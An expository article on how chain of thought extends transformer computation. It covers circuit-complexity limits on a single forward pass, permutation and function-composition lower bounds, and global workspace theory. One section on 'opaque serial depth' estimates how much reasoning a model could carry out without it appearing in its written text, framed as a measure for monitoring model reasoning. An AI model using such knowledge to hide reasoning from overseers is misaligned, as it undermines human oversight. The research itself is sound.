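# How Chain of Thought Extends Transformer Computation, and Whether Written Tokens Are Needed to Integrate Content

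## How language models generate text, and what a global workspace is

Chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its answer. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Nearly all the large ones are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In 2022 another Google team showed that these models can solve problems that had seemed beyond them if a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes how theorists have tried to explain the effect with computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources a machine needs to solve them. The effect also relates to an older debate in psychology. According to global workspace theory,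 one leading theory of consciousness, people combine information flexibly by passing it through a small shared store, one item at a time. A model that writes a step, reads it back and writes another looks a little like this, which raises the question of whether it needs the writing to combine what it has read.

Five cups sit at numbered places on a table, with a ball under the cup at place 1. Someone swaps the cups at places 1 and 3, then those at 3 and 4, 2 and 5, 4 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 5 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 1, and finally 1 and 5. A model asked where the ball is can answer immediately with a single digit, or it can write down the ball's place after every swap (3, 4, 4, 2, 2, 5, 3, 3, 1, 5) and give the last digit as its answer. Writing down the places lets the network run a longer chain of dependent operations before it answers, because of how a model produces each token.

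### One token at a time

A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. For each token of the input the transformer keeps a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the theory, write the starting vector at position $i$ as the sum of two parts, one for which token it is and one for where it stands:

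$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, $L$. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their output to each position's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector serves as a running record that every layer reads and updates. This record is called the residual stream.

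Attention works by matching. At every position the layer multiplies the vector by three matrices and gets a query, a key and a value. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, scaled by the key's length:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}}$$

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position $i$ receives the weighted average of the values. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Real models run many of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer.

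After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. A decoding procedure then picks one token, often with some randomness, and appends it to the input for the next pass. A forward pass and the choice of a token together make up one decoding step.

Nobody wants to recompute the whole prompt for each new token, and the mask makes that unnecessary, because a new token cannot change anything at the positions before it. As *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) sets out, the software therefore stores the keys and values for every layer and every earlier position. This store is the KV cache. *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper about sharing the cache between models, contains a compact formula for a decoding step. In slightly simplified notation:

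$$(y_t, \Delta C_t) = F(y_{t-1}, C)$$

The pass takes the last token $y_{t-1}$ and the existing cache $C$, and returns the next token and a small addition to the cache.

Suppose the cups puzzle takes up 60 tokens and the weights carry out the obvious procedure, though a trained model may well do something messier. In the first decoding step, the model runs all 60 positions through its layers in parallel and fills the cache. At position 60, attention heads somewhere in the middle layers fetch the starting place (1) and the first swap (1 and 3). A feed-forward network combines the two, the top layer gives "3" the highest probability, and the decoding procedure picks it.

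In the second step, the token "3" enters the network at position 61. At the bottom layer, its vector encodes only the token's identity and position. Layer by layer, the network uses the token's queries to retrieve the second swap, 3 and 4, from the 60 cached positions. It then outputs "4". The cache has grown by one position, and "4" enters at position 62.

Position 61 could pick up the 3 from the cache without a written token, but only in layers above the one that computed it. Attention in layer 20, for example, reads keys and values made from the vectors that *enter* layer 20 at earlier positions, so position 61 can use what position 60 computes in layer 20 only from layer 21 upward. The output of the top layer never enters the cache. A chain of operations that runs through the cache can therefore only move up the network, and it ends after $L$ layers however many positions there are. Only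 a written token can carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Answering the cup puzzle at once allows a chain of at most $L$ layers, while writing ten digits allows up to $10L$.

The model passes a great deal of information from position to position through its cache, but each generated token carries almost none back to the first layer. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, puts the cached state of one token at roughly 320 kibibytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits. Much of the disagreement about integration comes from people attaching different importance to these two routes.

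### Circuits, depth and the complexity classes

To prove what $L$ layers can never do, whatever the weights, theorists need a mathematical model of the forward pass, and they mostly use Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. It takes bits as input, each gate computes something simple from its own inputs, and the last gate outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The circuit's size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to serial depth. The familiar gates are AND, OR and NOT. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

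A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so we consider a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$, and ask how fast size and depth grow with $n$. The family must also be "uniform", meaning that some simple procedure generates the circuit for any given $n$, which prevents anyone from building in answers by hand. The comparison suits transformers because a model has the same number of layers for a prompt of a hundred tokens as for one of ten thousand. Majority gates are included because attention averages over many positions, and as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, a circuit of fixed depth can do that only if it has gates that can count.

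The table lists the five classes that matter most for chain of thought, from smallest to largest. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

| Class | What the machine may use | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with majority gates | Do more than half of $n$ voters say yes? |
| NC1 | Circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of $n$ | Where is the ball after $n$ swaps of five cups? |
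| L | A step-by-step machine with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of $n$ | Every town has a single signpost to one other town. Does following the signs from A lead to B? |
| NL | The same small memory, but the machine may guess and succeeds if some guess works | Towns have several one-way roads. Is there any route from A to B? |
| P | A step-by-step machine that runs for a polynomial number of steps | Given the full plan of a circuit and its inputs, what comes out? |

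Each class in the table contains the one above it, but nobody has proved that any of them is strictly larger than the one above. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, it remains open whether TC0 equals P, the classes at the two ends of the table. TC0 is known to be strictly larger than AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Theorists widely believe that the classes in the table also differ from each other, and decades of attempts to show otherwise have failed.

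Each problem in the lower four rows is among the hardest in its class, meaning that a TC0 circuit for it would put the whole class in TC0. A transformer that answers at once stays within TC0 under realistic limits on its numerical precision. When theorists write that such a transformer cannot follow the cups, they are assuming that TC0 does not equal NC1.

The complexity classes describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit, so a shallow circuit can still handle ten swaps. With five places there are ten possible swaps, so there are ten billion sequences of ten swaps. A circuit of small fixed depth could in principle store the answer to every one, though it would be extremely large. The theory only rules out a network that keeps the same depth and a reasonable size as the list of swaps grows.

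### Access consciousness and the global workspace

The philosopher Ned Block introduced the term "access consciousness" in 1995 because he thought researchers were conflating two ideas. One is phenomenal consciousness, his term for experience itself, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain. The other is access consciousness, which a state has if its content is ready to be used as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. Block did not consider the speech condition strictly necessary, because he wanted to allow for access consciousness in animals without language.

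Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads the word "poised" as a disposition, which means that a content can be access conscious while nobody is using it. Conversely, information can steer one particular response without being available for much else. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex, can often guess correctly whether an X or an O is in the part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. Yet they do not use this information as a premise, and Block cites the observation that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water there.

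Global workspace theory is an account of how information becomes available in Block's sense. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the brain as having many fast, specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, that are largely isolated from one another. In their account, conscious access consists of selecting one piece of information and broadcasting it to all of them. In people, the broadcast reaches the systems that produce speech, which is why experimenters treat a person's ability to report something as the main sign that it was conscious.

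Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, divide what the workspace does into uptake, broadcast and processing. The specialised modules run in parallel and can together handle enormous amounts of information, but the workspace is serial and small, so contents must compete for entry. The "attentional blink" illustrates this competition, since people who attend to the first of two images shown in quick succession fail to see the second.

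Their account of processing bears most directly on chain of thought. A word flashed too briefly to notice can still speed up the recognition of a related word, as "dog" does for "puppy". Baars held that this does not happen with compounds such as "potato soup", and concluded that joining the meanings of two words requires the workspace. If that is right and also applies to machines, a system without a serial workspace might relate contents to one another yet be unable to combine them into new ones. Both conditions are far from certain. The evidence is about people, and the mechanism a transformer's layers use to combine tokens has no obvious counterpart in a priming experiment.

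Researchers disagree about what global workspace theory explains. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI consciousness, describes the view that the theory explains access but not experience, and the reply that global availability is central to what people mean by conscious experience. The question about written tokens concerns only access, so answering it does not require settling this dispute.

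Applying the theory to a machine takes something more definite than a picture of a stage and an audience. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others broke it down into four conditions, which Butlin, Long and two co-authors restate in the commentary with Dehaene and Naccache:

- The system has several specialised modules that work in parallel.
- These modules connect to a workspace of limited capacity. The result is a bottleneck, and some form of attention has to select what gets through.
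- Whatever is in the workspace goes out to all the modules.
- What enters the workspace next depends on what is in it now, so that it can call on one module after another to carry out a complex task.

The third condition, global broadcast, requires the contents to reach all the modules, including those that supplied the information. The contents therefore have to travel back to where they came from, which cannot happen in a system where everything flows forward once. Dehaene and Naccache identify two ways a language model might make up for the missing loop. Successive layers carry out steps in series, much as a recurrent circuit does over time, and writing tokens closes a loop around the whole network.

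Not everyone accepts the conditions as requirements for consciousness. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers suggests that a system with enough capacity could make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without a special workspace. The bottleneck would then be a feature of brains rather than a requirement for consciousness. Butlin and Long treat such conditions as indicators. In their later paper with a larger group, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), indicators should raise or lower one's confidence that a system is conscious, but they don't settle the question.

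### What integration means, and four views of it

Here, integration means combining contents from different places or times into a result that different operations can later use. In the cup puzzle, the model combines "the ball is at 1" with "swap 1 and 3" and gets 3. If it can then use the 3 both to work out the next swap and to answer whether the ball is at an odd-numbered place, it has integrated the two contents. If the combination can only influence one fixed response, as in blindsight, the model has not integrated them. Integration in this sense requires less than a global workspace, because the result could be available to only three or four operations rather than to every module in the system.

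Whether a model can integrate content without writing involves several questions. One is whether any setting of the weights would let a single pass find the ball for every list of swaps, however long. The theorems address questions of this kind by treating the transformer as a machine whose program the theorist can choose. Another question is what a model learns to compute. As the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine stressed, a proof that suitable weights exist does not imply that training will find them, and a proof that no weights work for every case does not rule out a model that handles most cases well. A third question is whether the content is globally available. Suppose the ball's place after the second swap, 4, is somewhere in the residual stream. It may be readable only by the part of the network that tracks the cups, or the model may also be able to report it, compare it with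 a number in another sentence and use it in planning. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies correctly, but its intermediate digits are available only for the multiplication.

Researchers and philosophers have drawn four different conclusions about the role of written tokens in integration. Some think integration depends on them, because only a token takes a finished result back to the first layer, where the whole network can work on it again. Others think integration happens within a single forward pass, where later layers can already use what earlier layers have combined. They point to the J-space, a set of internal representations that a model is poised to put into words. A third group thinks the serial steps matter but the words don't, since a network could gain depth without writing anything if it ran through its layers repeatedly or fed a raw vector back to its own input. A fourth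 group thinks expressive power is little evidence either way about a workspace, because two systems can compute the same function while only one of them makes its intermediate results widely available.

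## What a single forward pass cannot compute

Because a transformer's depth is fixed, theorists can prove limits on a single forward pass that hold for any weights. The best-known limit is from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which shows that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a single forward pass can, so a single pass can only solve problems in TC0.

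### Turning a forward pass into a circuit

The proof's main assumption, called log precision, is that all the numbers in the vector at one position together take up at most $c \log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $c$ is a constant. That is enough to store the index of any position in the prompt, but too little to store the whole prompt in one vector. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on numbers with unlimited digits, and a single such number can hold an entire text.

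A vector of $c \log n$ bits can take only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ different values, so any function of it fits into a lookup table of polynomial size. A circuit can implement this table with one AND gate for each possible value and one OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates for the values where that bit is 1. Counting the NOT gates on the inputs, the circuit has depth 3. The function can be a dot product, an exponential or a whole feed-forward network, because the circuit stores the answers.

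Lookup tables can't handle the sums in attention, which run over all $n$ positions. There are far too many combinations of $n$ vectors to list. Threshold gates, which test whether at least (or at most) $k$ of their inputs are 1, can add up $n$ short numbers in some fixed depth, $d_\oplus$. A circuit can then reproduce one layer in five stages:

1. A lookup table gives the score for each pair of positions (depth 3).
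2. For each position, a threshold circuit adds up its $n$ scores, so that the weights can be scaled to sum to one (depth $d_\oplus$).
3. A lookup table divides each score by that total and multiplies the matching vector by the result (depth 3).
4. A threshold circuit adds up the $n$ weighted vectors (depth $d_\oplus$).
5. A lookup table combines the output of all the heads with the old vector and applies the feed-forward network (depth 3).

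All positions and heads go through these stages in parallel, so a layer costs a depth of $9 + 2d_\oplus$. Another lookup table, of depth 3, produces the starting vectors. For $L$ layers this gives

$$\text{depth} = 3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,L$$

This formula does not include the prompt's length, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a machine with logarithmic memory can print out the circuit for any $n$, which makes the circuit family uniform.

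The weights affect only the contents of the lookup tables, so no amount of training lets a single pass compute a function outside TC0. A different formula for the attention scores would not help either if it were still computed at log precision. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from processing all positions at once, the design choice that lets transformers train efficiently on huge amounts of text. Any equally parallel architecture will probably face a similar limit.

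TC0 is still a broad class that includes multiplication, division and sorting (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*). The bound is also nearly tight. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the prompt.

### When the bound drops to AC0

Only the two sums need threshold gates. In a transformer with "unique hard" attention, each position copies the value from the single highest-scoring position, so there is nothing to add up. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proves that such models stay within AC0, the class without majority gates. If attention instead averages over all positions tied for the highest score, the model can tell whether more than half of its inputs are 1, which is impossible in AC0.

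Low precision has a similar effect. To average over $n$ positions, a head has to give each of them a weight of about $1/n$, and a number with a constant number of bits cannot represent $1/n$ once $n$ is large enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta bring the results together roughly like this:

| Attention | Bits per number | A single pass stays within |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any number | AC0 |
| Softmax, or averaging over ties | Constant | AC0 |
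| Softmax, or averaging over ties | Proportional to $\log n$ | TC0 |

Real models use softmax and a fixed number of bits, often 16, so strictly they belong in the second row as $n$ grows without limit. Most theorists still work with the third row, which makes the more generous assumption. Since TC0 contains AC0, any problem too hard for the third row is also too hard for the second. All these results concern idealised models. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) observe that every earlier upper bound they review relies on some change to the definition of a transformer.

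### Composing permutations of five objects

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC0 is a general version of the cup puzzle. A permutation of five objects is any way of rearranging them. The permutation written 23451 sends the object at place 1 to place 2, the object at place 2 to place 3, and so on, with the object at place 5 going to place 1. Swapping the first two objects is written 21345. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that every permutation is a series of swaps of two objects (four are enough for five objects), so a list of permutations can be rewritten as a list of cup swaps.

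The task is to work out the combined effect of a list. Take the four permutations 23451, 21345, 14532 and 35142:

| Permutation applied | Places of objects 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 23451 | 2 3 4 5 1 |
| 21345 | 1 3 4 5 2 |
| 14532 | 1 5 3 2 4 |
| 35142 | 3 2 1 5 4 |

For example, after the first permutation, object 5 is at place 1. The second moves whatever is at place 1 to place 2, so object 5 moves there. The combined effect of the list is 32154.

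Combining the permutations from left to right takes one step per permutation, but combining them in neighbouring pairs is quicker. The first two combine to 13452 and the last two to 34215, and these results combine to 32154. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 permutations take ten rounds instead of 1,023 steps. A circuit whose depth grows with the logarithm of $n$ can do this, which puts the problem in NC1.

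Getting down to a fixed depth would require some shortcut. Counting how often each permutation occurs isn't enough, because the order matters. For example, 23451 followed by 21345 gives 13452, while the reverse order gives 32451.

In 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that the problem is complete for NC1, meaning that a list of permutations can encode any circuit in that class. His trick is to let "false" be 12345, which moves nothing, and "true" a permutation that moves everything. Suppose one input is 23451 when true and another is 31524 when true. To compute AND, apply the first input, then the second, then the first in reverse, then the second in reverse. If the first input is false, two of the four steps do nothing and the other two cancel out. The same happens if the second is false. If both are true, the result is 35214, which again moves every object and so can stand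 for "true" at the next gate. (A NOT gate needs only one additional permutation.)

Each of the four steps can itself be a list that encodes a smaller circuit, so each level of gates makes the list about four times as long. For a circuit of depth $k \log_2 n$, the list has about $4^{k \log_2 n} = n^{2k}$ permutations, which is polynomial in $n$. Any method that combined such lists in fixed depth would therefore solve every problem in NC1 in fixed depth.

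The trick needs at least five objects. With four, nesting the AND construction three levels deep always puts every object back where it started, so "true" and "false" become the same. Mathematicians call a group of permutations with this property solvable. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that transformers of constant depth can handle solvable groups, so one pass could in principle follow four cups through any number of swaps.

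For five objects, we get the conditional result behind most claims about what a single pass cannot do. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with log precision and a fixed number of layers can combine lists of permutations of five objects correctly at every length. (A model whose depth grew with the logarithm of the list would escape.)

This only means that such a model gives wrong answers on some lists, which would matter little if those lists were very rare. Building on work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, he and colleagues prove a much stronger version for lists drawn at random from the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. If a slightly stronger form of the same conjecture holds, the accuracy of any fixed-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size falls towards 1 in 60, the rate of pure guessing, as the lists get longer.

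The proof first randomizes the list of permutations $g_1, \dots, g_n$ by drawing random permutations $h_0, \dots, h_n$ and replacing each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1} g_i h_i$. The new list is completely random whatever the original was. In the product of the new list, the inserted permutations cancel between neighbours, so anyone who knows $h_0$ and $h_n$ can recover the original product. Hard lists therefore can't be rare exceptions. The rest of the proof shows that a circuit only slightly better than guessing on random lists could be turned into one that is right on every list.

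*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) finds the same structure as permutations of five objects in following a chess game, evaluating code and keeping track of who has what in a story. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) compares the problem to phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each relation roughly rearranges the people. It also lists graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. This problem is complete for L, so a single pass cannot solve it for networks of every size unless TC0 equals L.

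### Parity lies inside TC0

The parity problem is to determine whether the number of 1s in a list of bits is odd. TC0 contains parity, so the TC0 bound does not explain why language models have trouble with it. A circuit can solve the problem with three levels of gates, however long the list is. For every odd number $k$, the first level tests whether at least $k$ of the bits are 1 and whether at most $k$ are. The second level checks whether both tests succeeded for each $k$, and the third checks whether this happened for any $k$.

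The proofs that transformers cannot compute parity apply to transformers with unique hard attention or constant precision, which are limited to AC0. Parity is as hard as a problem can be for AC0, and the proof does not depend on any conjecture. Johan Håstad showed that the advantage over a coin flip on random bits shrinks almost exponentially with the length of the list. With enough precision, two layers of softmax attention can compute parity, as Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) point out in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*.

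So when a trained softmax model fails on parity, either its arithmetic is too coarse to hold the count or training did not find suitable weights. He and colleagues observed a failure of training on a different problem inside TC0. The task was to combine a list of pairs, each made up of an even permutation of four objects and a number of steps around a five-hour clock. A circuit of fixed depth can do this perfectly. Small transformers that answered immediately got a quarter of the lists of 128 pairs right, which is the accuracy a model reaches by narrowing down the answer as far as counting allows and then guessing among the remaining possibilities.

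### Joining two facts in one layer

The limits on permutations depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Other results use communication complexity, which counts the bits that pass between parts of the prompt instead of counting gates, so they need no conjecture.

*Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) illustrates the problem by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year a particular singer was born. Suppose the prompt contains a table $g$ of singers and their birth years and a table $f$ of years and prize winners, with the question at the end. The model has to find $f(g(x))$ for the singer $x$. Theorists call this function composition.

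Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that one attention layer cannot do this for all tables with $n$ entries if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log n$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the number of values each head returns and $p$ the number of bits per value. The paper explains the proof with three people. Faye has the table of winners, Grace has the table of birth years and Xavier has the singer's name. Xavier needs the answer, but Faye and Grace must send him their messages at the same time. Faye can't learn from Grace which year matters, so her message has to cover every year.

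There are $n^n$ possible tables for Faye, and with $B$ bits she can send only $2^B$ different messages. If $B$ is less than $n \log n$, she must send the same message for two different tables. Suppose the singer was born in a year for which these two tables name different winners. Xavier receives the same messages in both cases, so he gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them.

In a transformer, the last position has Xavier's role. Its query can depend on the singer but not yet on the year. For each of the $H$ heads, it receives from the other table a weighted sum, which is a vector of $d$ numbers, and one number for scaling the weights. At $p$ bits per number, the total is $H(d+1)p$ bits. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026), the open model Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 heads of dimension 128, and uses 16-bit numbers. The total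 is then 57,792 bits per layer, so a single layer of this width cannot handle every possible table with more than about 4,700 entries.

A second layer solves the problem. In the first layer the last position looks up the year, and in the second it uses the year to look up the winner. Kozachinskiy and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a small one-layer transformer fails even with infinitely precise numbers. Adding a recurrent network alongside the attention layer might help somewhat. For such hybrids, *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves a weaker lower bound, of order $\sqrt{n}$, and leaves open whether that bound is the best possible.

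### Longer chains of facts

Chen and colleagues extended the argument to decoders, the masked transformers that generate text, with any fixed number of layers. Their task is a longer chain of lookups in which each result helps determine where to look in the next table:

$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \quad i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = z_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1})$$

The prompt lists the tables in reverse order of use, so the table for the last lookup comes first. The extra values $w_1, \dots, w_{L-1}$ come at the end. In the Nobel example, $w_1$ could be the choice between physics and chemistry.

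Both features of the prompt prevent shortcuts. The mask blocks information from later tokens from reaching the early tables' positions, so the computation there can't depend on the question. The middle positions have access to the earlier tables, so neighbouring tables could be combined there in advance, but every lookup after the first also depends on one of the values at the end, so this would require preparing for all the possibilities at once.

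Chen and colleagues proved that an $L$-layer decoder cannot solve this task whenever

$$H \cdot d \cdot p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

The product of the number of heads, the dimension and the precision is, up to a small factor, the number of bits that attention can bring to one position in one layer. The proof shows that after each layer, the later positions would have received exactly the same information from many different versions of the earlier tables. After $L$ layers, these versions still include two that require different answers.

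With $L+1$ layers the same task is easy, even if $H \cdot d \cdot p$ grows only as a power of $\log n$. It is also easy for a model that can write down each result. But the bound on model width is extremely weak. The exponent is already 1/256 for two layers, and Kurtulush calculates that for Qwen-2.5-7B the theorem takes effect only for prompts whose length is a number with more than $10^{34}$ digits.

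The proof requires both the mask and limited precision. Without the mask, a transformer needs only about $\log L$ layers for the task, and proving comparable limits for unmasked transformers would be a breakthrough on circuit problems that have been open for decades. According to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, nobody has yet proved a comparable bound for multi-layer transformers with infinite precision.

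### Why composition bears on integration

Integration combines content from different places, but the TC0 bound has little to do with where content is located. A single majority gate in a circuit can take the whole prompt as input. Composing permutations is hard because it takes many dependent steps, so a model that fails to compose a list of 10,000 might still be able to combine any two of them.

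The results on function composition are more relevant, because they concern cases where a fact in one part of the prompt determines which fact in another part matters. Looking up a single fact takes little computation. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that one softmax layer of constant size can retrieve any one of $n$ bits when the index comes last. Small recurrent networks can't do this with any fixed number of layers, because they have to compress everything they have read before they receive the index. Softmax attention can access all the earlier contents, but it cannot use the result of one lookup to guide another in the same layer.

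Integrating facts from the prompt therefore uses up layers. (Facts stored in the weights differ because the feed-forward network can apply them without moving anything between positions.) Combining two facts from the prompt takes two layers. The first layer retrieves the year, which stays in the residual stream at the last position, where every later layer can use it to find the prize winner or compare it with another date. A model with dozens of layers can thus join quite a few facts before it writes anything, but it can't complete a chain of dependent lookups that is longer than its stack of layers.

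## What writing intermediate tokens adds

A chain of dependent operations can climb at most $L$ layers in one forward pass, and each written token lets it start again from the bottom. Since no connection in the network leads back to an earlier position, a path can pass through each written token only once. If the model writes $T$ tokens before its answer, a path makes at most $T+1$ climbs:

$$\text{longest path} \le L\,(T+1)$$

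A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can run a chain of 60,060 layers, compared with 60 if it answers at once. The chain only gets that long if each token depends on the one before, so copying 1,000 words from the prompt adds almost nothing to it.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses the wiring argument to estimate how much reasoning a model could do without any of it appearing in its text. Its measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest path with no interpretable step. If written tokens count as interpretable, this is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes.

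Engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, measure depth by counting successive operations, each on at most two numbers. Adding up eight numbers has a depth of 3, because four sums of pairs can happen at once, then two, then one. The paper's upper bounds on depth for Google's open Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Doubling the length of the text raises the bound by only 8 for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. The true depths may be lower, since nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a given network.

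Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers with vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

For 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. A chain through 1,000 written tokens could be about 5.2 million operations long. (The formula allows any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation, so its results are not comparable with the Gemma figures.)

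By this measure, no open model that writes a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write more. Outsiders don't know the depth of closed models. However, Sheffield and his co-authors, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's present frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

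These figures depend heavily on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at 23,571 if the intermediate drafts count as interpretable, close to the 21,235 of a comparable Gemma 4 model that writes one token at a time. If the drafts don't count, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The wiring argument also relies on attention being the only way information moves between positions. Some recent models include recurrent layers, which pass a state from each position to the next within the same layer, so a path can lengthen without moving to a higher layer.

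### Chain length as a computing resource

A long path is useful only if some setting of the weights puts it to work. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that such weights exist for a very wide range of problems, and they also proved limits. They compared transformers with Turing machines, the standard model of step-by-step computation. A Turing machine has a fixed number of internal states and a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. (It can have several tapes, each with its own head.)

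Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the class of problems that some transformer solves by writing $t(n)$ tokens after a prompt of length $n$. $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems that a Turing machine solves in a number of steps proportional to $t(n)$, and $\mathsf{SPACE}(s(n))$ those for which it needs a number of cells proportional to $s(n)$. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

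$$\mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

The time bound comes from counting operations. The model processes $n + t(n)$ positions, and at each one it compares a query with at most $n + t(n)$ keys. A Turing machine can therefore do the same computation with about $(n + t(n))^2$ operations on short numbers.

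The space bound holds because the Turing machine stores only the written tokens and recomputes the forward pass from the beginning for each new one. A single pass is in TC0, which is contained in L, so it needs only logarithmic working memory, which the machine can erase afterwards. The KV cache therefore saves a lot of time but contains only information that the tokens already determine.

A transformer can recognise every regular language if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the prompt's length. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can recognise in one reading. Tracking a ball through a list of cup swaps is a task of this kind, with one state for each position. Some regular languages are complete for NC1, so a chain of this length lets the transformer solve problems it cannot solve without one, unless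 TC0 equals NC1.

A chain of thought of linear length can also do any computation that a Turing machine can do in linear time. But it can't recognise every context-free language, the kind that describes nested structures such as brackets, unless all these languages can be parsed in roughly quadratic time. With a quadratic number of tokens, a transformer can decide whether one town can be reached from another by one-way roads, by searching the road network.

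With a polynomial number of intermediate tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The theorem's upper and lower bounds coincide in this case because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. For a 10,000-token prompt, a chain of quadratic length would have 100 million tokens. Chains whose length grows only logarithmically add little, if any, computational power.

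### Writing the running product

The problem of combining permutations of five objects, which a single pass probably cannot solve at every length, becomes easy if the model writes the combined effect so far after each item. For the list of four permutations worked through earlier, it writes:

23451, 13452, 15324, 32154

Suppose each of the 120 permutations has its own token. At every step, the last written token enters at the bottom of the network, attention fetches the next permutation from the prompt, and a feed-forward network combines the two. There are only $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ possible pairs, so the feed-forward network can use the same fixed table for a list of any length.

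Merrill and Sabharwal's proof for regular languages follows this pattern, with the machine's current state in place of the running product. To find the next item in the prompt, the model has to work out how many tokens it has written. For a prompt of $n$ items, it writes $n$ states and then a yes-or-no token.

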